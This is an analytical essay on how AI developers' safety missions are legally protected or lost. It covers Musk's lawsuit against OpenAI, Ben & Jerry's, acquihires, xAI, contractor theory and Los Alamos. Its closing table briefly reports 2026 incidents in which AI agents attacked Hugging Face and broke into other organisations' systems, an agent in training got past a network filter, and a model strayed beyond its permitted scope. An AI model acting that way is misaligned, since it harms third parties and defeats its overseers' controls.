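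On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been prepared "to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026).

The jury answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026), so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Daily Journal reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the company to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. Two law professors told the court that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit business, which had created a great deal of value for the nonprofit.

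Musk immediately announced an appeal, but Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a law firm's account citing court filings up to 10 August 2026, reports that he had not filed a notice of appeal, contrary to some headlines. His other claims were still before the judge, so he had first asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the part he had lost. The same account reports that she had not done so. The remaining claims mostly concern competition, and in July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole case. The Ninth Circuit appeal described in International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* is in a separate trade-secret case brought by xAI.

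The case therefore leaves open whether a donor can enforce an AI developer's founding purpose. In American law, the attorney general normally enforces such a purpose, unless the donor reserved the right to do so when making the gift. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came without conditions. A future donor could avoid that argument with a written agreement that states the purpose, requires regular reports and reserves the right to sue.

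Time limits are a problem for anyone trying to enforce a mission. For Musk's three claims, the cut-off dates were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, and the jury found that any harm to him came earlier. Microsoft made its $10 billion investment after all three dates, in January 2023. A company usually drifts from its purpose in small steps, and the first may look too minor to justify a lawsuit. By the time the change is obvious, a court may decide that the time limit started running years ago. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a case over a charitable trust, which is another reason the state is a better enforcer than a donor.

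### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben & Jerry's used a contract to create a group of independent directors who could enforce its social mission. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, the merger agreement let these directors choose their own successors and overrule Unilever to protect the mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations. Fried and Reiter report in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that the two sides settled their disagreements in private for about 20 years.

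This division broke down when a decision affected both the mission and the business. In July 2021, the independent directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they thought the licensee's sales were inconsistent with the company's mission. Unilever objected, and in 2022 it sold the brand and distribution rights to the licensee. Ben & Jerry's sued to stop the sale. A federal judge in New York refused an emergency order because the company had not shown that waiting for a trial would cause irreparable harm, and the two sides settled that December. The licensee could keep selling the ice cream indefinitely.

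Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again in November 2024, accusing it of restricting its activism. It later added complaints about the dismantling of its board and the loss of funding for its charitable foundation. In 2025, Unilever separated its ice-cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, into The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board then lost her position, according to RetailDetail's *Rechter verwerpt meeste klachten Ben & Jerry’s tegen Unilever*.

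On 21 August 2026, a federal judge dismissed most of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). According to RetailDetail, the judge dismissed seven of the ten claims against Unilever and part of an eighth. The two claims that survived in full concern overdue payments to Ben & Jerry's and to Palestinian almond farmers. The case continues with Magnum as the defendant.

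Magnum welcomed the decision (Mishra, 2026, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*). Co-founder Ben Cohen wants to buy Ben & Jerry's back, but Magnum has ruled that out. Cohen said the dispute is about whether Ben & Jerry's will keep taking "stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

The agreement probably gave the directors real influence for two decades, since Unilever had a good reason to avoid a public fight. It failed once Unilever thought that giving way would hurt it more than fighting. Unilever then transferred the disputed rights to someone else, and the directors had to ask a court to undo a completed deal. An AI customer with a copy of the weights could bypass a safety committee in the same way, and much faster.

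The claims about money may have lasted longest because a court can easily check whether a company paid a sum on time, while damage to a social mission is much harder to measure. An AI contract should therefore tie its safety promises to events that leave a record, such as a written hold or the date of a release.

### Giving the invented trust a right to sue

The hypothetical developer's trustees cannot yet go to court if a hold is broken, because they are not a party to the development contract and own too few shares to sue over the charter. The contract should name the trust as a *third-party beneficiary*, a non-party that can enforce specified promises, and bar the two companies from changing those promises without the trust's consent.

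| Broken promise | Who can sue | Main evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product company releases a held model | The developer or the trust | The written hold and the product company's server records | An order to switch the model off, and payment of everything it earned |
| The companies agree to end the committee's holds | The trust | The amended contract | A ruling that the change has no effect |
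| The product company withholds its fee during a hold | The developer or the trust | Payment records | Payment with interest |
| The developer's directors ignore the public benefit | Shareholders with 2 per cent | Board minutes and messages | An order reversing the decision, and rarely damages |

If the product company released a held model, the trust would need a court order within days. Both companies should agree in advance that such a release would cause irreparable harm. Delaware courts usually give weight to a clause like this, and it would help the trust argue irreparable harm, the point on which Ben & Jerry's lost in 2022.

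The trustees also need evidence and money. The contract's auditor should send its findings to the trustees and the companies at the same time. The trustees' $5 million a year already pays for technical advice and testing, so the developer should put $10 million into a separate legal fund at the start and have no power to withdraw it. Delaware lets the parties to a large contract extend the time limit for suing to as long as 20 years, so the trust could still sue if the companies drifted slowly from the mission. Anyone who buys either company should have to accept the same terms.

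### Duties that no contract can remove

Governments can impose safety duties that the two companies cannot waive. The EU AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the *provider*, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider must document the model for regulators and companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Its provider must test for serious dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

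Legal form can therefore change who is responsible. If the hypothetical developer licenses its own model to the product company in Europe, the developer is normally the provider. If the product company commissions a model and launches it under its own brand, it may be the provider even though the developer did all the training. The contract should reflect this, but regulators will look at what the companies do, whatever the contract calls them.

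A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is large. The European Commission's guidelines generally set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original. If the developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the product company would cross that threshold by using more than 2 × 10²⁵ to modify it, and would then have a provider's duties only for its changes. But a company can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that computing, so the development contract still has to forbid removing them.

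Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, that is small compared with a $125 million quarterly payment from its customer. The Commission can also order the developer to withdraw the model from the European market, which would cost it much more. A company that builds products on the model can complain to the Commission about a safety failure without suing its supplier.

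American regulators can also act without being party to an agreement. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that in October 2026 the FTC used its consumer-protection powers to demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards. In Illinois, SB 315 requires annual audits of the developers it covers, starting in 2028. Their value as evidence will depend on whether the auditors check what a developer did or only what it promised in its policies. The auditor in the invented contract works for the two companies, so they could agree to narrow its job or stop paying it, but they could not cancel an audit that state law requires.

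## How a separation comes undone

The invented trustees' right to sue would be little use if the developer's researchers had already left. A court can enforce a charter or a contract against a company, but it can't make people work there. AI developers have lost their independence or their mission, often with no change to their founding documents, because staff threatened to leave together, a larger company licensed the technology and hired the team, or an owner changed the company.

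### The staff leave: OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board had about as much legal power over its chief executive as any board could have. OpenAI was a nonprofit in control of a for-profit business, so no shareholders could vote its directors out. Investors had accepted this. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that OpenAI's website advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The board had six members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman, so the other four could dismiss Altman.

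On the evening of Thursday 16 November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of those four directors, scheduled a call with Altman for the next day. Altman learned on the call that the board had dismissed him. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, the directors briefed Microsoft but no other investor, and OpenAI's managers found out from the public announcement. By the end of Friday, Brockman, three senior researchers and dozens of other staff had resigned.

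On Saturday, angry investors pressed for Altman's return, and Fortune (2023) reported that evening that he might soon get his job back. Microsoft also prepared in case the talks failed. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that he had feared a mass departure. He wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from founding a new company or joining Google or xAI, according to Courthouse News. The American Bazaar reports that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ them and much of OpenAI's staff.

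On Sunday, the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. On Monday morning, hundreds of OpenAI employees published a letter calling on the board to resign and reinstate the two men, and threatened to follow them to Microsoft if the board refused (CNN, 2023). By Monday night, 743 of OpenAI's 778 employees had signed, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, and Microsoft had confirmed it was ready to hire them all. Sutskever also signed. More than 100 customers had contacted OpenAI's competitors, according to a report cited in CRN's *7 Things To Know About OpenAI’s Turmoil*.

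Altman was back on Tuesday, four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

No court or shareholder vote overturned the board's decision. The directors could legally have refused the employees' demands and kept the company's name, its models, its charter and 35 employees. But Microsoft already ran OpenAI's computers and held a licence to its technology, so the other 743 could have resumed much of their work there, under a board with no duty to humanity. If the directors had held out for the sake of safety, they would probably have lost their ability to improve it. DeepMind's founders never had this kind of leverage over Google.

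The case is weaker evidence about safety than people sometimes assume. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, not concern about AI safety. The board also handled the dismissal badly, giving staff almost no explanation and its managers no warning. A board that could point to a specific danger in a specific model might keep far more of its researchers. Since nobody moved to Microsoft, we also don't know how many of the 743 would have gone.

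There were warning signs before that weekend. A single partner could offer the staff a place to continue their work, and many employees had a financial stake in the company's growth.

A no-hire clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have made the employees' threat to leave slower to carry out and less attractive to them. Suppose the clause had barred Microsoft from employing OpenAI's staff for a year without the board's consent. The employees could still have gone to Google or xAI, but neither had a licence to OpenAI's models, so they would have had to start again from memory. The directors would have had more than a weekend to explain themselves.

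### A customer hires the team: Inflection and Microsoft

Four months later, Microsoft did hire most of the staff of an AI developer, Inflection, which Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman had founded in 2022. Suleyman had also co-founded DeepMind, and Hoffman was the backer who had pledged $1 billion to help DeepMind leave Google. Inflection made Pi, a chatbot designed to be a supportive companion.

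Inflection was a public benefit corporation. Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023) wrote in *An Inflection point* that they had chosen this form because AI needed "a responsible, safety-first approach". Its stated public benefit was to use AI to improve human well-being and productivity while respecting individual freedoms and working for the common good.

On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their 70 or so colleagues, but it did not buy Inflection. In a licence-and-hire deal like this one, a large company licenses a developer's technology and hires its key staff, and the developer remains a separate company with the same shareholders. The table follows the description of the deal by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA removed the sums from its published decision, so the table takes them from Bloomberg's *Microsoft to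 pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*, which relied on one unnamed source.

| Part of the deal | What it did | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|
| Job offers | Moved almost the whole team to Microsoft | Not public |
| Non-exclusive licence | Let Microsoft use Inflection's existing technology | $620 million |
| Waiver | Stopped Inflection and its shareholders from suing Microsoft over the hiring | About $30 million |
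| Line of credit | Let Inflection borrow more from Microsoft, with fewer restrictions | Not public |
| Transition services | Had some of the departed staff help Inflection keep running | Not public |

The licence fee probably paid for more than the models. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no interest in a second chatbot or in Pi's users, and that it took the licence so its new employees could use their know-how without risking a lawsuit. The money also gave investors a reason to accept the deal. Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024) reports that Inflection used the fee to pay some investors one and a half times what they had put in. At that rate, $650 million would cover only $433 million of investment, a third of the $1.3 billion that Inflection raised in 2023, so the fee can't have paid every investor on those terms.

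Inflection's public benefit purpose bound the company's directors, and nothing in the published terms transferred it to Microsoft, where the people who wrote it now worked. Normally only shareholders could have sued over the purpose, and many of them were getting their money back. Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) announced a new chief executive, Sean White, and a turn towards custom models for businesses. In August 2024, Inflection said it would limit how much free users could talk to Pi, to save computing power.

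A year after the deal, White still described Inflection as an independent public benefit corporation, according to Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025). The company now promotes new tools for Pi and states its mission in much the same words as before. It has therefore kept its promise formally, and perhaps in substance. But it made that promise when it was training models to compete with OpenAI's, and the team that could do that has since left.

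### What the regulator found

The CMA investigated whether hiring a team could count as a merger. Microsoft argued that it couldn't, because each person had resigned and accepted an individual offer, the deal did not depend on how many accepted, and Inflection still owned its technology and could license it to anyone. In Microsoft's view, it had acquired "bare assets", as any company does when it recruits.

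The regulator, the CMA, disagreed. In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), it reasoned that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing it, so the team is the core of the business. Microsoft had gained people who already shared projects, priorities and ways of working, an advantage it couldn't have got by recruiting the same number of people who hadn't worked together. The team and its know-how were enough by themselves to make the deal a merger, and the licence strengthened that conclusion. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Microsoft/Inflection Sets the Roadmap for CMA Analysis of “Acquihire” Transactions* (2024), no competition authority had published a decision on such a deal before.

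The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal in September 2024. Pi had a very small share of British chatbot use and had struggled to gain users, and competitors could easily copy its features. The finding concerned competition because merger law gave the CMA no reason to ask what would happen to Inflection's public benefit. A developer with a strong safety mission and few customers would therefore get little protection from a similar review. Merger law also does not cover every form of influence. In March 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023).

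Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, another chatbot company, in August 2024. It took a non-exclusive licence, reportedly for about $2.7 billion, and hired the two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and some of their researchers. Most of Character.AI's staff stayed and kept the chatbot running, so more of the business survived than at Inflection, but it lost the people best able to train new models. The buyer's hold on the people it hires can also be brief, as Shazeer has since left Google for OpenAI.

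The clearest warning sign at Inflection was that Microsoft had already invested in the company and lent it money before becoming the buyer. Another was that Inflection had raised a great deal of money but gained few users, so its founders had reason to look for a richer company to join. A customer that suddenly wants a broader licence than its products need may be preparing for the same kind of deal.

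An ordinary veto over the sale of the company would not have stopped this deal, because nobody sold the company. The invented developer's charter should follow the CMA's reasoning and define a sale by its substance. It could treat any arrangement as a sale if one company receives a licence and hires more than 20 of the 80 researchers within a year. The developer would then need the votes of four directors and three trustees to grant the licence.

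The trustees should also control any waiver of legal claims. Microsoft reportedly paid $30 million for promises not to sue over the hiring, so it evidently thought Inflection or its shareholders might have a claim. If the trustees alone could waive such claims, a buyer would have to negotiate with people who did not expect a share of the proceeds.

### The owner changes the company: xAI

xAI kept its team but lost its legal purpose, the reverse of what happened at Inflection. Musk incorporated the company in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of the PBC, with a general purpose of having a positive effect on society and the environment. Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of its performance and a public report, according to The Decoder.

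xAI ended that status in May 2024 by filing a document with the state, and made no announcement. The public learned of it more than a year later, after a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology found the filings and CNBC reported them. Even Musk's own lawyer seems not to have known. In May 2025, he was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation in court papers against OpenAI, which Musk was suing for abandoning its own purpose. A summary of CNBC's report on Dailymotion adds that xAI had never published the impact reports expected of such a company.

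xAI's missing reports were the main warning sign. If the company had published one every year, readers would have noticed when it stopped. Its ownership was another warning sign, since Musk controlled the company and no foundation or trust had the power to object.

Musk then merged xAI with his social network X in 2025, and later with SpaceX. A Nevada filing of 2 February 2026 completed the SpaceX merger, in which investors received shares instead of cash, and named SpaceX as the managing member of xAI's holding company (BetaNews, *SpaceX absorbs xAI in $1.25T merger ahead of record IPO this year*, 2026). In May, Musk said he would dissolve xAI as a separate company and that its models would become "the AI products from SpaceX" (Mint, *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means*). xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026).

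In three years, a separate developer with a public purpose had become part of a rocket company. The merger had little effect on the mission, because xAI had given up its legal commitment almost two years earlier, but it made that commitment harder to restore. Before February, xAI could have regained its old status with another filing. Now SpaceX would have to adopt a public purpose for its whole business or separate the AI developer again.

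A charter requiring an independent trust's consent to give up public benefit status would have slowed this down, and the invented developer's charter already has such a term. That charter should also require the developer to publish any change to its purpose at least 30 days before filing it. The product company's contract can also require the developer to remain a public benefit corporation, so that dropping the status in secret would be a breach. Musk might have refused terms like these. Investors and customers can most easily insist on them when a developer is new and needs their money.

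### When leaving or selling is the better choice

A developer that abandons its mission risks losing the researchers who joined because of it, provided they are free to leave. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic because they wanted a company that gave safety more weight. No court or regulator would have forced OpenAI to change direction at their request, but they could use their skills to build a different kind of company. They also gave OpenAI a strong new competitor, which may have sped up the whole industry.

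OpenAI's employees could defend their November 2023 letter on similar grounds. If a board dismisses a capable chief executive for poor reasons and won't explain itself, a threat by staff to leave may be the only check on the directors, since staff have no vote and the attorney general is unlikely to act within a week. But the threat is just as effective against a board that had good reasons for the dismissal.

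A no-hire clause should therefore restrict the customer, not the researchers. Such a clause would have kept OpenAI's staff out of Microsoft for a year but would not have stopped Anthropic's founders from starting a company. Researchers who care about a mission can usually join or start another developer. A customer that wants to escape a safety committee has a particular reason to hire the people the committee oversees.

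Absorption can also rescue a developer that is running out of money. *Илон Маск ликвидирует ИИ-стартап xAI*, an article on the Russian business site RB.RU that cites Bloomberg, reports that xAI was spending about $1 billion a month on training and data centres. SpaceX earned an estimated $8 billion in 2025, enough to cover eight months of that spending, and planned to raise as much as $75 billion by listing its shares. Without a rich parent, xAI might have had to dismiss staff or sell its models to whoever would pay.

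A bankrupt developer can no longer protect anyone, because its safety researchers leave and its creditors want the best price for the model weights, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The trustees in the invented example should therefore be able to approve a rescue quickly, on condition that the buyer keeps the release gate and the limits on use. They should be more suspicious if the proposed rescuer caused the shortage of money, for instance by withholding the fee it owes the developer.

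### Where the invented developer is weakest

An owner like Musk poses little risk to the invented developer, because no single shareholder controls it and its charter makes removing the trust slow and difficult.

A staff revolt is more likely, since the researchers own shares. But the safety committee can delay a model without dismissing anyone, which gives staff much less reason to resign than the events of that November did. The committee also gives its reasons in writing, so the researchers can judge whether the delay is justified.

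The product company is the biggest danger to the separation. It already has the delivered models, 20 researchers who understand them, and the computers the developer uses for its first two years. If it lost patience, it could end the contract early, make the $95 million termination payment, and offer each of the 80 researchers $1.5 million in shares, the amount each gave up by moving. The shares would add $120 million, bringing the total to $215 million, less than half of one year's fee. The company would then pay for salaries and computing directly, as it did before the separation.

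The company still couldn't take a model the committee was holding, but the people who built it would remember most of what they had done. They could probably build a similar model faster the second time, and no outside committee would have to approve the new model.

The contract needs a no-hire clause to close this gap. The product company would agree not to employ the developer's researchers during the contract or for 12 months afterwards without the trustees' consent, and to pay the developer $3 million for each one it hired anyway. Hiring all 80 would add $240 million and bring the total to $455 million, nearly a full year's fee. The clause should also cover any new company the product company funds or controls, because otherwise the product company could pay the researchers to found one.

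Lawyers would have to draft this clause carefully, because competition law in the United States and Britain can forbid companies from agreeing not to hire each other's staff. A narrow restriction that supports a genuine joint project is easier to defend. Courts may also refuse to enforce the $3 million payment if it looks like a punishment rather than a fair estimate of the cost of replacing someone. The clause should end early if the developer gives up its public benefit status or can no longer pay its staff.

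That last exception is necessary, but it means the product company could still get the team, more slowly, by letting the contract expire. The developer spends about $42 million a month, so without other income its $125 million reserve would last three months. The no-hire clause would then lapse, and the researchers' former employer would be the obvious place for them to go. A second customer paying $250 million a year would stretch the reserve to six months, which may be long enough to find a third customer.

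## Testing whether a private contractor has kept its safety mission

The hypothetical developer could still neglect safety even if a no-hire clause and a second customer kept it independent. It could shorten its tests, assign them to lower-paid staff and report that everything went well. It might do all this without breaching its contract, and the product company might never notice.

### Why contractors cut quality

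Governments face the same problem when they pay companies to run prisons. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when a government should provide a service with its own employees rather than hire a contractor. They built on the theory of incomplete contracts that Hart had developed with Grossman.

In their model, a manager runs a facility under a contract that fixes the price and the basic service. The manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c*(*e*) but reduces quality by *b*(*e*), and effort *i* into improving quality, which adds *β*(*i*) after expenses. The contract mentions neither, so the manager can do both without breaking it. If effort is measured by its cost, the public would like the manager to maximise

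*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*

A private contractor controls the facility, so it can cut costs without asking anyone and keep the whole saving. To earn anything from an improvement, it has to bargain with the government, and they split the gain equally. It therefore maximises

*c*(*e*) + ½*β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*

The damage to quality, *b*(*e*), has dropped out, so the contractor cuts costs too much. It also improves quality too little, because it gets only half the benefit. A public employee needs the government's consent for either change, and the government can replace the employee and keep part of the idea. The employee maximises

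(*λ*/2)[*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*)] − *e* − *i*

where *λ* is 0 for an employee whom anyone could replace and 1 for an employee whom nobody could. The employee takes the damage into account but has little reason to cut costs or improve anything.

Suppose shortening safety tests would save $20 million, do $19 million of harm and take $2 million of effort to arrange. The public would lose $1 million overall, but a contractor would gain $18 million and shorten the tests. An employee would get at most half of the $1 million left after subtracting the harm, which is less than the effort required, and so would leave the tests unchanged. Now suppose a better test would be worth $10 million and take $4 million of effort to develop. A contractor would receive $5 million and develop it, but an employee with a *λ* of one half would receive $2.5 million and wouldn't.

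Contractors are therefore the better choice when cutting costs does little damage, as with garbage collection. Employees are better when the damage nearly cancels the savings and either improvements are unimportant or the employees are hard to replace. Hart and colleagues put the police and the armed forces in this group and, less confidently, prisons.

Their evidence on prisons is thin, as they acknowledge. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state still rated all three as excellent, partly because they may have counted injuries differently. In New Jersey, ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration detention centre by assuming lower wages than its competitor. The contract specified what kinds of workers it should hire, but ESMOR found it could hire people who had guarded goods in warehouses.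 When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

ESMOR had also broken an explicit promise to train its guards, and the immigration service did little about it despite having officials on site. An auditor at the hypothetical developer would be just as ineffective if nobody acted on the findings.

### When competition or reputation helps

Competition can fully correct the contractor's incentives only if customers choose their own supplier, can judge quality for themselves and have other suppliers at every level of quality. A contractor that cuts quality then has to accept a lower price, so it bears the loss itself. Hart and colleagues think this could work for schools, because parents can compare them, but much less well for hospitals, because patients often can't tell whether a hospital skipped something to save money.

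AI customers quickly notice when a model writes bad code or leaks their data, and they can switch to another. But they can't easily tell whether a developer skipped a test for a rare disaster, and most of the harm from such a disaster would fall on people who never bought the model. Developers also lose out to competitors if they release late, so competition may improve the kinds of safety that customers can see at the expense of the rest.

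Hart and colleagues didn't model reputation, but they point out that a government can replace a bad supplier whether it is a company or a public manager, so the threat of replacement doesn't clearly favour contractors. Reputation also depends on what the customer values. The invented developer badly wants its $2.5 billion contract renewed, but the product company will remember a late model more clearly than an accident that was avoided.

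### Which conditions hold for AI

AI development fits several parts of Hart and colleagues' theory. No contract can specify safety fully, and the developer can save money in ways that the customer won't see. Hart and colleagues assume that cutting costs never does more damage than it saves, though they note that poor training of prison guards might be an exception. With AI, a $20 million saving could plausibly lead to billions of dollars of harm, which makes a contractor's incentives more dangerous than in the original model.

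Other conditions favour a contractor less clearly. Improvements matter enormously in AI, which is a reason to give developers strong incentives. But leading researchers are very hard to replace, so a product company would have to reward its own researchers nearly as well for their ideas, and it would lose little innovation by employing them.

Hart and colleagues mostly assume that the customer is a government that cares about everyone affected. This is where their theory fits worst, because a product company cares mainly about its shareholders. In the example of the shortened tests, suppose that the product company would bear only $4 million of the $19 million of harm. Its own researchers could then offer it a net gain of $16 million by shortening the tests. An irreplaceable researcher would receive $8 million of that for $2 million of effort, so the tests would be shortened in house too.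 The theory therefore gives a good reason to distrust a private AI contractor, but it doesn't show that the same researchers would be more trustworthy inside a product company.

Ownership does affect how soon someone can step in. Hart and colleagues argue that a government should never hand its nuclear weapons to a private company, because it can dismiss a general on suspicion but would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting against a company. The United States has nevertheless used contractors for decades to run the laboratories that design its nuclear weapons, while keeping ownership of the sites and the weapons.

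### Los Alamos National Laboratory

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, has had three kinds of operator. The University of California, a nonprofit, ran it from the Second World War until 2006. Los Alamos National Security then ran it until 2018. Project On Government Oversight's *Nuclear Contractor's Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent* describes that company as a for-profit partnership between the university and the engineering company Bechtel. Triad National Security, a nonprofit-led group that again includes the university, won the current contract on 8 June 2018, according to a Department of Energy contract document (2021).

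The government reimburses the laboratory's costs and also pays the operator a fee. For 2014, the for-profit operator could have earned $63.4 million in fees. *More WIPP Fallout*, a statement by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, divides this into $17 million in fixed fees and around $40 million in incentive fees, although those figures add up to only about $57 million.

Los Alamos is not a clean test of the theory about prisons, because an operator whose costs are reimbursed doesn't keep what it saves. Hart and colleagues say their model doesn't cover such contracts. Holmström and Milgrom's work on measured and unmeasured tasks fits Los Alamos better, because the operator had more to gain from meeting the government's targets than from cutting costs.

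On 14 February 2014, a drum of plutonium waste from Los Alamos burst 2,150 feet underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a government repository elsewhere in New Mexico, and released radiation. The Department of Energy's Accident Investigation Board concluded in 2015 that the accident was preventable. Workers packed nitrate salts with an organic cat litter meant to absorb liquid, and the mixture heated up until the drum failed. The board blamed weak procedures at the laboratory and poor oversight by both the operator and the government, but did not find that anyone had chosen the litter to save money.

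The government called the accident a "first-degree performance failure" and cut the operator's fee for the year by 90 per cent, to $6.25 million (Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015)). Campaigners had asked for the incentive fee to be cut by at least half (Exchange Monitor's *Watchdog Groups Call for Major Fee Cut For Lab Contractor*). The operator also lost a year of its contract, according to Physics Today's *NNSA cuts funding for LANL contractor* (2015).

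The financial penalty didn't last. The operator earned $58.9 million for running the laboratory in fiscal year 2016, Exchange Monitor reports. But in December 2015, early in that fiscal year, the government had decided not to extend the contract because the operator had repeatedly missed performance goals over four years. KSL reports that officials also proposed docking $7.7 million for later incidents, including one that burned a worker over 30 per cent of his body. Losing the contract probably mattered more than losing one year's fee to a company that expected to run Los Alamos for many more years.

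The repository's own operator was treated more leniently. In the year of the accident, when radiation escaped from the site, the government rated the operator's environmental, health and safety performance "Satisfactory" and paid it $256,028 of a possible $512,026 for that category, according to the Department of Energy's *FY14 Fee Determination Scorecard*. A reader could not have learned of the release from the rating alone.

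### Why before and after prove little

Los Alamos had serious problems under its nonprofit operator, before a company took over in 2006. In 2004, the laboratory's director halted most of its work after a laser injured a student's eye and classified disks seemed to be missing. Its later safety problems therefore cannot simply be blamed on the switch to a company.

Several things changed in 2006 besides the profit motive, including the size of the fee, the managers and the way the government measured their work. The University of California was involved in all three periods. One burst drum is also too little evidence of a trend, since an operator could pack waste badly for years before a drum burst.

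A comparison with another laboratory in the same year is slightly better. The University of California and Bechtel were also leading partners in the for-profit company that ran Lawrence Livermore, the other main nuclear design laboratory. In 2014, that company earned 91 per cent of the fee at stake for its nuclear weapons work, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *FY 2014 Performance Evaluation Report Fee Determination Letter*. Two for-profit operators with the same main partners had very different results that year, which suggests that local management and the work itself mattered a great deal. But the two laboratories handle different materials, and fee scores cover much more than safety.

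Los Alamos also stopped most operations at its plutonium facility in June 2013 over fears of an accidental nuclear chain reaction, and those operations were still mostly stopped in late 2014. The shutdown can count against the for-profit operator for letting the problem develop, or in its favour for accepting a long and embarrassing stoppage. Pauses by AI developers are hard to interpret for the same reason.

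### Promises that AI developers have weakened

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that one developer's pause does little good if others carry on. McDonnell and Rozenshtein take the same view of safety at a single company.

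That may be true, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the pledge. The new policy removes the unconditional promise when competitors are close, which is when such a promise is most useful because a developer is most tempted to continue.

On the same day, Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military use, and Anthropic refused it two days later. Within one week, under the same trust and founders, Anthropic gave up one safety commitment and accepted punishment to keep another. It is therefore too simple to say that Anthropic has either kept or abandoned its mission.

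OpenAI's change to its mission statement is weaker evidence. Its tax filing for 2023 described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". The filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely" and a phrase about being unconstrained by the need for financial return, and gave the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

The newer wording was already the opening of OpenAI's longer mission statement, which goes on to say that the company will try to build "safe and beneficial" AGI. Critics understandably read the change as a company deleting an inconvenient word, but it probably changed no legal duty, because OpenAI's promises to the two attorneys general rest on its certificate of incorporation, not its tax forms. The deletion would be much more serious if OpenAI had also cut its safety testing at the time, and the filing doesn't show whether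 it did.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have also paused work for safety reasons. Some of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. This stage can be risky because the model may act on real computer systems while it learns.

| Developer and date | What it stopped | Reason or trigger | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
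| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models nearing release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July | It restarted the large run on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests, and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks | Its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests | It released Claude Fable 5.2 by mid-November |
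| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training got past a network filter | It released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its permitted scope | It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |

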